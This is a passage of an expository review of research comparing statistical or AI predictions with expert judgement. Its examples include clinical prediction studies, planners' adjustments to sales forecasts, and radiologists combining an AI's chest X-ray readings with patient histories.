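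*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were, on average, about 10% more accurate than clinicians. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and clinicians in 6% to 16%. The rest were roughly ties, which favour the formula in practice because it costs much less to use. In most of the few studies that clearly favoured clinicians, the clinicians had more information than the formula used.

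Defenders of clinical judgement often replied that the researchers had picked poor clinicians. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), answered that critics had had 25 years to produce better ones and hadn't. He knew of no study in which clinicians beat a statistical method when both used the same codable facts. The philosophers Bishop and Trout go further, arguing that experts should sometimes hand their caseload to a formula simple enough for a clever eight-year-old to use. This is well supported as advice about whose answer to use, but it is harder to say whether the formula would work without the expert at all.

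### Too many broken legs

The best-known argument for overriding a formula also comes from Meehl's book. A sociologist's formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would stick with the formula, which leaves out broken legs only because they are so rare that none occurred among the 750 cases used to build and test it.

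Few facts are as decisive as a broken leg. A 90% chance that the professor will go means odds of nine to one, so a new fact justifies reversing the prediction only if it is more than nine times as common on evenings when he stays at home as on evenings when he goes out. Suppose the sociologist learns that the professor has a headache, and that the professor's headaches are three times as common on evenings at home. The chance that he will go then falls from 90% to 75%. The headache is evidence that the formula lacked, but if the sociologist reverses the prediction whenever the professor has a headache, he will be wrong three times out of four.

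Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong changes than right ones. They suggested that clinicians might gain an advantage if they overrode less often, though they said nobody had studied this adequately. Even the leading advocates of formulas therefore thought that clinicians might recognise some real exceptions.

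People easily forget how rare such exceptions are. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made obvious errors, even though no psychologist he knew of had done better than the formula. The staff may well have been right about the errors they noticed. But to justify dropping the formula, they would also have needed to count the cases where it looked obviously wrong and turned out to be right.

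### Gathering facts and combining them

Jack Sawyer, another psychologist, pointed out in *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (1966) that the dispute had run two activities together. Somebody or something has to gather the facts about a case, and then somebody or something has to combine them into a prediction. A person or a mechanical procedure can do either job:

| | A person combines the facts | A formula combines the facts |
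| --- | --- | --- |
| A person gathers the facts | A counsellor interviews a student and forecasts her grades | The counsellor rates her motivation and a formula uses the rating |
| A test or instrument gathers the facts | A psychologist reads a sheet of test scores and makes a diagnosis | A formula turns the scores into a diagnosis |

Sawyer reviewed 45 studies and found that formulas were better than clinicians at combining facts, however people had gathered them. Formulas did best when they had both test results and human observations. He suggested that clinicians might contribute most by recording their judgements in a form a formula could use, instead of making the prediction themselves.

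Hillel Einhorn tested this idea on pathologists in *Expert Measurement and Mechanical Combination* (1972). Three of them examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They rated nine features of each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients had since died, so Einhorn knew how long each had survived. As Dawes reports, the correlations between the overall ratings and survival were practically zero, and some had the wrong sign. But a regression on the same doctors' ratings of the nine features did predict survival.

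If Einhorn had recorded only the overall ratings, he would probably have concluded that the pathologists could see nothing useful in the biopsies. Rescaling the severity ratings would not have helped, because they were unrelated to survival. The useful information was in the nine judgements the pathologists made before each overall rating. So even when an expert's final answers add nothing to an AI's, she may still have noticed something that would improve the AI's predictions. To find out, an organisation would have to ask for her observations as well as her conclusion.

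This evidence is weakened by the fact that the pathologists were rating severity, not forecasting survival. They may have followed the textbook meaning of severity, or doctors may have prolonged some lives by treating the worst-looking cases more aggressively. An earlier study in Meehl's book avoids the first problem because its experts also predicted the outcome directly. Experienced readers of social-work files rated several features of clients' initial interviews, and a crude formula based on those ratings correlated 0.62 with later ratings of the clients' progress, and 0.52 on 47 new cases. When the same readers predicted progress themselves, their predictions had no validity and they didn't agree with one another.

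Later research on interviews reached a similar conclusion. *Making decisions from an interview* used a large database of structured interviews with a known outcome for each candidate, and found that mechanically combining ratings on separate dimensions predicted outcomes better than the overall judgement did.

### A formula that copies the judge

If experts combine facts badly, a formula might improve on them just by imitating them. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, tested this with 29 clinical psychologists. Each had judged how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, using 11 scores from the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. Even so, 25 of the 29 models predicted the diagnoses better than the psychologist they copied.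 When he built the models on a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

The average gain was small, from a correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnosis to 0.31. Goldberg explained it with an equation that splits a judge's accuracy r into two parts:

r = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²).

Rₑ is how well the best weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis, and Rₛ is how well a weighted sum predicts the judge's ratings. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums. C is the correlation between what they leave unexplained, so it reflects any valid pattern that the judge sees but a weighted sum can't express. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ 0.46, Rₛ 0.77 and C 0.08. The first part comes to about 0.24 and the second to about 0.05. Replacing the psychologist with the model sets Rₛ to 1 and removes the second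 part, which leaves 0.31. The replacement loses some real insight but gains more by applying the same weights to every case, which a bored or tired psychologist doesn't do.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists also cancelled much of their inconsistency, so modelling the pooled ratings mainly removed insight. The pooled ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnosis, and a model of those ratings correlated only 0.33.

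It would be natural to conclude that each psychologist had a sound policy and applied it unevenly. Dawes doubted this. He and Bernard Corrigan built models with random weights, making sure only that each variable counted in the right direction, and compared their correlations with the outcomes:

| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
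| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Artificial values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights or better in every task except the artificial one, and equal weights beat both in every task. The judges' particular weights therefore added little. Dawes argued that experts are valuable because they know which variables to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Once those choices are right, poorly chosen weights do little harm to a weighted sum. For example, if two standardised variables are uncorrelated, a sum that counts the first twice has a correlation of 0.8 with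 a sum that counts the second twice.

Goldberg's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much a psychologist could add to a formula fitted on the true diagnoses. The best weighted sum of the scores explained about 21.2% of the variation in diagnosis. Adding the typical psychologist's ratings, with C at 0.08, would raise that to about 21.7%, and adding the pooled ratings of all 29 would raise it to about 22.5%. The formula was therefore close to efficient relative to these psychologists. But they had only the 11 scores that the formula used, and they had never met the patients. In Einhorn's study, by contrast, all of the regression's information about the biopsies came from the pathologists.

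### What the formula needs from outcomes and instruments

The pathologists in Einhorn's study supplied the observations, but the regression had the advantage of data on how long the patients had lived, which showed how much each observation mattered. The pathologists therefore failed partly because they combined their observations badly and partly because they lacked knowledge that only an institution with records could supply. They may have had mistaken beliefs about what some features meant, and perhaps they rarely learned what became of the patients whose biopsies they examined.

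Such records take time to build. Dawes advises having at least 15 to 20 cases for each variable before trusting fitted weights over equal ones, which for nine features means 135 to 180 patients. In his graduate admissions example, predictions using weights fitted on past students had a correlation of 0.38 with later faculty ratings when tested on other students, while equal weights gave 0.48. Equal weights can be set without outcome data, but someone still has to know whether each variable should raise or lower the prediction, and nobody can show that the rule beats the expert without following up some cases.

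Experts' observations may also lose their value as instruments improve. In 1972 a formula could use the features of a biopsy only if a pathologist rated them. Software can now measure many such features from a digital image of the slide, and an AI trained on images and outcomes may find others that no pathologist has named. The pathologist's ratings would then have residual value only if adding them to a formula that already used the software's measurements improved predictions for new patients. We can't tell from Einhorn's result whether they would do so for a present-day system, but a hospital could test this by having its pathologists rate a few hundred slides before they see the AI's output, then checking whether the ratings improve the predictions.

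## Sales forecasts adjusted by company planners

Companies forecast demand for each product to decide how much to produce or stock. Software usually makes the first forecast by extrapolating past sales. A planner then reviews the figures, at least for important products, and changes some of them to account for things missing from the software's data, such as a promotion next month, the loss of a customer or a shortage. Unlike the psychologists in Goldberg's study, who had only the scores that the formula used, planners often have relevant information beyond what the software uses.

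Suppose the software forecasts sales of 100 bottles of a shampoo. The planner knows that a supermarket is about to promote it and raises the forecast to 160, but sales turn out to be 115. She was right that the software's forecast was too low, yet her change tripled the error from 15 bottles to 45. A quarter of her change would have given a forecast of exactly 115. Half of it would have given 130, which is no closer than the software's forecast. Nobody can know the right fraction for a single product in advance, but a company can work out the best average fraction, k*, from its records of past forecasts and sales.

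### Forecasts from four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected such records for more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies. Three made drugs, food and household products and forecast monthly, while the fourth was a retailer that forecast weekly. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, a 2006 working paper by the same researchers, describes how staff from forecasting, marketing, production and sales typically met to compare the software's figures with promotion plans, weather forecasts and news about customers, and then agreed on a final number. The manufacturers adjusted 63%, 92% and 61% of their forecasts. The retailer adjusted 14% in one group of products and 8% in another.

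In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. The results depended heavily on whether the planners raised or lowered the forecast. The errors in this table are average percentages of actual sales, and the last column shows how well a company would have done by simply repeating the previous period's sales:

| Adjustments in Fildes and colleagues | In the right direction | Software's error | Error after adjustment | Error of repeating last sales |
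| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers, raised | 66% | 29.1% | 39.6% | 39.8% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 72% | 46.9% | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| Retailer, raised | 49% | 32.1% | 64.9% | 27.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 80% | 40.9% | 28.5% | 24.5% |

The manufacturers' increases look like the shampoo example. Where planners raised a forecast, the software's figure was typically 9.8% too low, and the planners' figure was typically 9.4% too high. They had picked out products that the software was underestimating, but raised the forecasts about twice as far as they should have. A minority of very bad increases caused most of the loss of accuracy, since the median error fell slightly, from 20.2% to 17.6%.

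When the retailer's planners raised a forecast, sales exceeded the software's figure only about half the time, so the software had shown no typical bias for them to correct. On this evidence, their increases contained almost no useful information about demand. However, Fildes and colleagues found that the retailer's staff often confused the forecast with a decision about how much to stock. A person who enters 160 because she wants 160 bottles on the shelf may not expect to sell 160, so her record is poor evidence of how well she could have predicted sales.

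The planners' successes also count for somewhat less because none of the companies had tuned its software properly. When the retailer's planners lowered forecasts, they did much better than the software, but they would have done better still by copying last week's sales. They may have been correcting bad software without knowing anything that good software would have missed. When the manufacturers' planners lowered forecasts, they were clearly more accurate than if they had copied last month's sales. This is stronger evidence that they knew something more, though a better statistical method might have found part of what they knew.

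### Why increases do more harm than cuts

Optimism probably explains some of the difference. Planners preparing a promotion expect it to succeed. Fildes and colleagues found that forecasts tended to be too high after planners raised them, and were still somewhat too high after many of the cuts.

Another reason is that companies usually worry about running out of stock. In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) ran an experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters. Each saw a target for how reliably the company should keep products in stock. Such a target should affect how much the company orders, but not how much it expects to sell. When the target was high, participants tended to forecast too high, particularly during promotions. In earlier experiments, people had made the same mistake even when researchers told them to ignore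 the target and paid them for accuracy.

A planner also can't cut a forecast by more than 100%, but she can raise it without limit. At the manufacturers, the average increase was 57.5% and the average cut was 21.7%. Of the cuts, 47% went in the right direction but not far enough, compared with 34% of the increases. Such a change always improves the forecast. The study probably exaggerates the contrast between cuts and increases because it measured error as a percentage of actual sales, which can exceed 100% when a forecast is too high but not when it is too low.

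Small changes tend to fail because planners make them when they have little to go on. A planner who has heard a vague rumour may add 5%, while one who has seen the signed order for a promotion may add 50%. Among the smaller half of the manufacturers' increases, 55% were in the right direction, compared with 74% of the larger half. At the retailer, the figures were 36% and 61%. People also see patterns in random movements. Fildes and colleagues mention a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which participants kept adjusting forecasts even though a display showed that the changes were costing them money.

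After the manufacturers' planners adjusted a forecast in the wrong direction, a third of their next adjustments were also in the wrong direction. Such repeats should have been rare if the planners had often been right about an event and wrong only about the month.

### Reweighting the adjustments

Fildes and colleagues then tried to recover whatever information the adjustments contained. For each company, they fitted one rule for increases and another for cuts, which predicted sales from the software's forecast and the planner's adjustment. They fitted these rules on roughly the first 80% of the data and tested them on the rest:

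| Adjustments in the test period | Software's error | Planners' error | Error after reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manufacturers, raised | 32.3% | 42.5% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 52.6% | 29.8% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 30.3% | 47.7% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, lowered | 35.2% | 23.6% | 18.9% |

Reweighting beat the planners in every group. It had little to improve in the manufacturers' cuts, because the planners had already given their information roughly the right weight. The manufacturers' increases had made the forecasts worse, and reweighting only brought the average error back to about the software's level, though it reduced the median error from the software's 21.0% to 18.9%. The retailer's results look better, but the rules also changed the weight on the software's own forecast, so some of the gain may have come from correcting the software, which the company could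 have done without planners.

A company without enough records to fit such rules could average the model's forecast and the manager's. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, studied five business forecasting situations where a statistical model and a manager each made a forecast. A combination of the two always beat either one alone. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two. As a practical rule, they proposed giving the model and the manager equal weight.

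Equal weights suit that situation because, if the model and the manager are about equally accurate, the best weight on each is a half, however much their errors overlap. Even when equal weights aren't optimal, they give a lower squared error than either the model or the manager alone as long as k* is between 1/4 and 3/4.

Blattberg and Hoch's rule assumes that the manager's forecast is independent of the model's. A planner who adjusts the software's figure has already mixed the two, so averaging her final forecast with the software's just halves her adjustment. This helps if she tends to adjust too much and hurts if she adjusts too little. In the retailer's test data, halving the planners' increases lowered their error from 47.7% to 38.5%, still well above the software's 30.3%. Halving their cuts raised their error from 23.6% to 27.8%.

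### The same weight for every product

A planner may know about a promotion for one product and have nothing to add about the next 19. She should then change the software's forecast a lot for that one product and leave the other forecasts alone. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong found that people tend instead to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using much the same weight every time. This habit, which they call naive advice weighting, leads people to follow the algorithm too closely when they know something important and not closely enough when they don't.

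The damage can be large. Imagine 20 products for which the software forecasts sales of 100 each. It is exactly right about 19 of them, but a promotion will lift sales of the other to 180. The planner knows about the promotion and correctly expects 180 for that product. For each of the others, her own rough guess is 40 units too high or too low. Here is what happens under three policies:

| Policy | Total error on 19 ordinary products | Error on the promoted product | Total |
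| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Half software, half planner every time | 380 | 40 | 420 |
| Planner for the promoted product, software for the rest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner's overrides make the total error more than five times as large, although she knows the one fact that would eliminate it. Shrinking all her adjustments by the same fraction would recover little of the value of that knowledge, because even the best single weight on her forecasts would reduce the software's squared error by only about 17%. A company that estimated one k* for all her work could therefore conclude that she was nearly redundant.

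In the first experiment, online participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Balakrishnan and colleagues confirmed the bias towards giving the algorithm's predictions a constant weight and found that it raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, they told participants which features the algorithm used, but not how it used them. This reduced error by 25%, because participants could better tell which of the facts they knew were already reflected in the prediction. In a third, they steered participants away from averaging their own predictions with the algorithm's and towards adjusting the algorithm's predictions based only on their private information. This reduced error by 34%.

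Neither remedy gave participants new facts about the products, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain their earlier mistakes. But participants sometimes had valuable private information by design, so the experiments can show how people waste such information but not how often a working planner has any.

A company can also apply this remedy by changing what it asks its planners. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use, instead of asking for their own forecast. The algorithm then uses the answer as an input. They prove, in a simplified model, that this gives more accurate predictions when human judgement contains random error. A planner who forecasts from scratch has to estimate the effects of the season, the trend and the promotion, and can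 get each wrong. If she estimates only the effect of the promotion, her mistakes about the season and the trend don't affect the forecast.

### Planners working with machine learning

Machine-learning systems can use prices, promotions and weather as well as past sales, so planners may have less to add to their forecasts than to those from the simple software in the four companies. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes an analysis by Naghmeh Khosrowabadi, Kai Hoberg and Christina Imdahl of 30 million forecasts that an AI provider's system made for a large European grocery retailer. The planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, again partly because of optimism. But changes can fail to improve accuracy on average and still be in the right direction, as the manufacturers' increases in the older study were.

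*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a reanalysis of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies, provides more direct evidence that planners may have little to add. Adjustments improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of products, though large downward adjustments usually helped. There was only weak evidence that planners made effective use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or not very informative. A procedure for removing bias improved the adjusted forecasts, but this doesn't show that the planners' judgment had value once the bias was removed, because the procedure may simply have corrected a general tendency to forecast too high.

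In *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026) used about 575,000 observations to study a multinational retailer's move from a traditional forecasting model to an AI system. They also ran two laboratory experiments. Managers lowered forecasts that were too high, raised forecasts that were too low, and made smaller changes as the algorithm improved. They also reacted more strongly to errors when they believed the forecasts came from AI, even when its performance was identical to a traditional model's. The managers were clearly responding to real errors, but if they were mainly reacting to the system's recent ones, the retailer could program the system to make the same corrections.

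Companies care about profit as well as accuracy. A field experiment in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) compared an automated inventory system at a spare-parts chain with one whose forecasts merchants could override. The overrides raised profit by 4.92% on average. The researchers also found that better forecasts need not mean higher profits. A merchant who orders too many of a cheap part with a high margin may make the forecast worse and still earn the company money. Her success would be a good reason to keep her involved, but it wouldn't show that she could predict the system's errors.

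Planners seem most likely to retain an advantage where the system has little relevant data. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analysed a simple override in which a person caps the algorithm's output. If the algorithm approaches the best decision as data accumulate and the cap doesn't improve, the cap usually adds nothing once there are enough data. It can still help if the algorithm lacks some fact about the market, uses the wrong kind of model or learns from corrupted records. Chen and colleagues also describe an earlier field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants' changes reduced profit overall but raised it for growing products with short sales histories.

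AI systems may soon have access to some of the facts that only planners have now. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that an AI agent built on a language model revise the statistical forecast in the planner's place, choosing from a restricted set of changes and citing evidence for each. An agent with access to the promotion calendar could account for next month's shampoo offer as soon as the planner could, but it would miss what a buyer had told her in conversation unless she wrote it down.

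## Radiologists given an AI reading and the patient's history

Sales records rarely show what a planner knew when she changed a forecast, but in an experiment researchers can choose which facts each expert sees. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with professional radiologists reading chest X-rays. They separately varied whether the radiologists received an AI's output and whether they received the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. This let the researchers measure how much the history helped and how the radiologists used the AI's output.

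A patient's history can change what an image means. A cloudy patch on a lung X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. Pus from pneumonia is a likely explanation if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer becomes more likely if they don't.

### Who took part and what they saw

The experiment involved 227 radiologists and 324 patient records from Stanford University's healthcare system. A radiologist saw each X-ray in one of four conditions: alone, with the AI's probabilities, with the patient's history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that is old by current standards. Its developers had trained it on 224,316 chest X-rays and no other patient information.

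Most of the radiologists (159) read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33, staff of a Vietnamese healthcare group, read each of 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient so that they would forget the earlier one. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI's output and then with it. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (something unusual about the heart or the centre of the chest).

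The researchers told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, described its past accuracy and showed them 50 examples of its output. In a survey afterwards, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate, so general distrust doesn't explain much of what follows. The participants were also about as accurate as the radiologists who originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, which suggests they took the task seriously.

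Many chest findings have no definitive test, so there was no independent record of which patients had them. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists at Mount Sinai to read every X-ray together with the history, and counted a finding as present if the average of their five probabilities was above 50%. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel of experts.

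### The history helped and the AI's output did not

The AI agreed with the panel better than 78% of the radiologists did, so most of them would have done better by copying its probabilities. The measure of agreement was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient who has a finding than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and the AI scored 0.85.

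They did pay attention to it. Without the AI's output, their probabilities differed from the AI's by an average of 21 percentage points, and seeing the output reduced this gap by 18.3%. But it didn't bring them any closer to the panel:

| Average distance from the panel's verdict, in percentage points | Without history | With history |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without the AI's output | 22.6 | 21.7 |
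| With the AI's output | 22.9 | 22.1 |

Giving radiologists the patient's history reduced the distance by 0.9 points, or 4.0%, a small but statistically significant improvement. Showing them the AI's output increased it by 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance. The history helped about as much when radiologists could also see the AI's output, as one would expect if the history contained information the AI lacked.

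The radiologists moved towards a more accurate AI without becoming more accurate on average, because the benefits and harms of seeing its output cancelled out. The output made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and less accurate when the AI was unsure. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but made those who had been confident that nothing was there less accurate.

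The measure of distance exaggerates some of this harm, because an accurate probability can score worse than an overconfident one. Suppose that 30% of a group of patients have a finding. A radiologist who says 30% for all of them will be 42 points from the verdict on average, while one who says 10% will be 34 points away. An AI that made radiologists rightly less sure could therefore appear to make them less accurate. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the radiologists' treatment decisions also agreed with the panel less often when the AI was unsure.

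### What the radiologists could add to the AI

To test whether the radiologists knew anything useful, Agarwal and colleagues used the radiologists' readings made with the patient's history but without the AI's output, so that misuse of the output could not affect them. A simple regression combining these readings with the AI's probabilities had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. This means the regression would rank a patient with a finding below a patient without it 12% of the time, instead of 15%.

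So, at least when the panel's verdict counts as the truth, the radiologists had residual value and the AI was not efficient relative to an institution that records both sets of probabilities. The regression gave every radiologist's reading the same weight. Their accuracy varied widely, so a rule that gave better radiologists more weight might have gained more.

The radiologists' advantage may have come from the patient's history, from things they noticed in the image that the AI missed, or from both. In the terms borrowed from Fama, an advantage from the history would be evidence only against strong-form efficiency, while an advantage from the image would be evidence against the semi-strong form as well.

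For some findings, there is little sign that the radiologists had anything to add. The AI beat 89% of them at detecting atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and so did the combination. The percentile also didn't change for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) or pneumothorax (air around the lung). It rose from 54 to 60 for tubes, implants and other hardware. Percentiles are a coarse measure and some of these findings are rare, so small gains could be hidden. Still, a hospital would be wrong to assume that a radiologist who improves on the AI for one finding will do so for all.

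### Counting the same X-ray twice

Agarwal and colleagues used a model of belief updating to work out how the radiologists had lost the benefit of the AI's advice. The model uses odds, so a probability of 80% becomes 4 to 1. The AI's output has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common that output is among patients with the finding than among patients without it. The model is

log posterior odds = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds).

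A perfect updater has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses the likelihood ratio that applies given what she has already seen. In this model, automation bias means b > d, and automation neglect means b < d.

Suppose a radiologist looks at an X-ray and puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1. The AI then gives a high probability. Taken alone, this output is 4 times more common among patients with pneumonia. But the AI is reacting largely to the same white patch that she has already noticed. Among patients whose X-rays look like this to her, the output is only 1.5 times more common in those with pneumonia. The correct odds are therefore 4 × 1.5, or 6 to 1. If she treats the AI as an independent witness, she gets 4 × 4, or 16 to 1:

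| How she updates | Odds | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the AI | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Updates correctly | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Automation neglect only (b = 0.5, d = 1) | 4.9 to 1 | 83% |
| Signal dependence neglect only (b = d = 1) | 16 to 1 | 94% |

When d is 1, automation neglect can't make the advice harmful. With b between 0 and 1, the radiologist moves her odds in the right direction but not far enough, so they end up between 4 and 6. If this changes her decision, the threshold for acting must lie between 4 and her new odds. The correct odds of 6 are also above that threshold, so her new decision is right.

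Signal dependence neglect removes this protection. Her estimate of 94% is further from the correct 86% than her estimate was before she saw the AI's output. If she recommends an invasive test only when the odds are above 10 to 1 (about 91%), seeing the output leads her to recommend a test that she would otherwise have correctly decided against.

She can even revise her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a probability of 30% for a finding that about 15% of patients have. Taken alone, this raises the odds by a factor of 2.4. But if she has seen clear signs of the finding, she should expect the AI to give a much higher probability, so 30% may be evidence against it. If the correct likelihood ratio is 0.5, her odds should fall from 4:1 to 2:1. If she double-counts, they rise to nearly 10:1. Similarly, when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised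 their estimates on average, although the correct average response was to lower them.

### The fitted estimates

To estimate the correct likelihood ratios, Agarwal and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from each radiologist's unaided probabilities and the AI's. They compared three versions of the updating model, using 11,420 readings from radiologists who had seen the same patients with and without the AI's output. The version in which radiologists treated the AI as independent fitted much better than the two in which they allowed for the overlap. Its estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists showed both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect.

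These two errors partly offset each other. In the pneumonia example, a radiologist with the fitted weights would report odds of about 4.9 to 1, which is too low but better than ignoring the AI. The errors don't offset each other when the AI's output points one way taken alone and the other way given what she has seen. This happened in 22.5% of readings:

| The AI's output taken alone, compared with its correct meaning | Share of readings | Observed change in distance from the panel | Change in the fitted model | Change for a perfect updater |
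| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same direction, no stronger | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −1.8 | −20.8 |
| Same direction, stronger | 52.4% | +3.2 points | +0.1 | −1.0 |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points | +2.3 | −8.5 |

The fitted model predicts the direction of each change but greatly underestimates the size, so radiologists must also have been doing something the model leaves out. Weighted by each row's share, the observed changes add up to almost zero, while a perfect updater would have moved nearly 8 points closer to the panel. These figures measure how much the AI could have helped the radiologists, not the reverse.

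The evidence for double-counting is stronger than the evidence for automation neglect. The radiologists gave the two main findings an average probability of 23%, although the panel found them in only about 15% of cases. Part of what looks like a correct response to the AI may therefore be a correction for the radiologists' own overestimates. When Agarwal and colleagues recalibrated the radiologists' unaided probabilities before fitting the model, the version with double-counting still fitted best, but b became 0.60 and d 0.64. By this estimate, the radiologists gave the AI almost as much weight as their own readings, and gave both too little.

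The reassuring result about automation neglect also doesn't strictly apply when d is below 1. A radiologist whose own odds are 20 to 1 and who acts above 15 to 1 should still act if the AI's output is completely uninformative. But a d of 0.88 shrinks her odds to 14 to 1, so she doesn't act.

The data don't fit a simpler explanation that Agarwal and colleagues considered, that fear of liability makes radiologists raise their estimates when the AI rates a finding likely but never lower them when it rates one unlikely. Radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI rated a finding very unlikely. Paying some of them for accuracy also made no significant difference.

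### Which radiologists benefited

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI's output. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for characteristics that would identify these radiologists in a subset of 140 participants. Years of experience, specialising in chest radiology and having used AI before did not predict who would benefit. Weaker radiologists didn't consistently gain more than stronger ones.

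Yu and colleagues also found that the AI's largest errors reduced radiologists' accuracy the most. When the AI's probability differed from the panel's by more than 80 points, seeing it increased the radiologists' error by about 17 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that radiologists struggle to tell good output from bad, but this result is weak evidence for that. Anyone who gives the AI any weight, even the ideal weight, will tend to do worse on cases selected because the AI was badly wrong. Harm in cases where the AI's prediction is uncertain is stronger evidence, because a radiologist can see that uncertainty before deciding.

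In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists across 15 findings. Their agreement with the panel was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more from the AI. One would expect this if the main difficulty is judging when to rely on one's own reading. But the association is modest, and it was not statistically significant under two other measures of calibration.

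### When the truth is other radiologists' opinion

Judging answers against the panel's verdict may make human judgement look better than it is. Radiologists learn from similar textbooks and cases, so the participants and the panel probably share some mistakes. If the AI correctly contradicts such a mistake, the experiment counts it as an AI error. The radiologists' apparent ability to improve on the AI could therefore consist partly of knowing what other radiologists would say.

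A further problem is that the panel had also read the history. A doctor's note that mentions suspected pneumonia could push both a participant and the panel towards pneumonia, whether or not the patient had it. This would make them agree more often and make the history look valuable.

Agarwal and colleagues repeated the analysis with several other standards. The effects below are changes in the distance from the standard, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets. Each is the effect of giving the history or the AI's output alone:

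| Standard | Effect of the history | Effect of the AI's output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Panel's verdict (main analysis) | −0.9 (0.4) | +0.3 (0.4) |
| Panel's average probability | −0.7 (0.3) | −0.6 (0.3) |
| Panel's verdict, clear cases only | −0.4 (0.3) | +0.7 (0.4) |
| Panel, counting a finding as present above 30% | −1.1 (0.4) | −0.1 (0.4) |
| Other participants who had the history | −1.4 (0.4) | +0.8 (0.4) |
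| Other participants who lacked the history | +0.3 (0.4) | +1.9 (0.4) |
| Panel's verdict, after recalibrating participants | −0.2 (0.3) | 0.0 (0.3) |

The researchers describe their results as qualitatively robust. This seems fair for the AI's output, which never helped by more than 0.6 points, but the benefit of the history is much less secure. It was largest when the standard came from participants who had read the history, and it disappeared when the standard came from participants who hadn't. The experiment can't show whether this happened because the history merely influenced everyone who read it or because it revealed real disease that the other participants couldn't have known about. The benefit was also too small to distinguish from chance in the clear cases and after recalibration.

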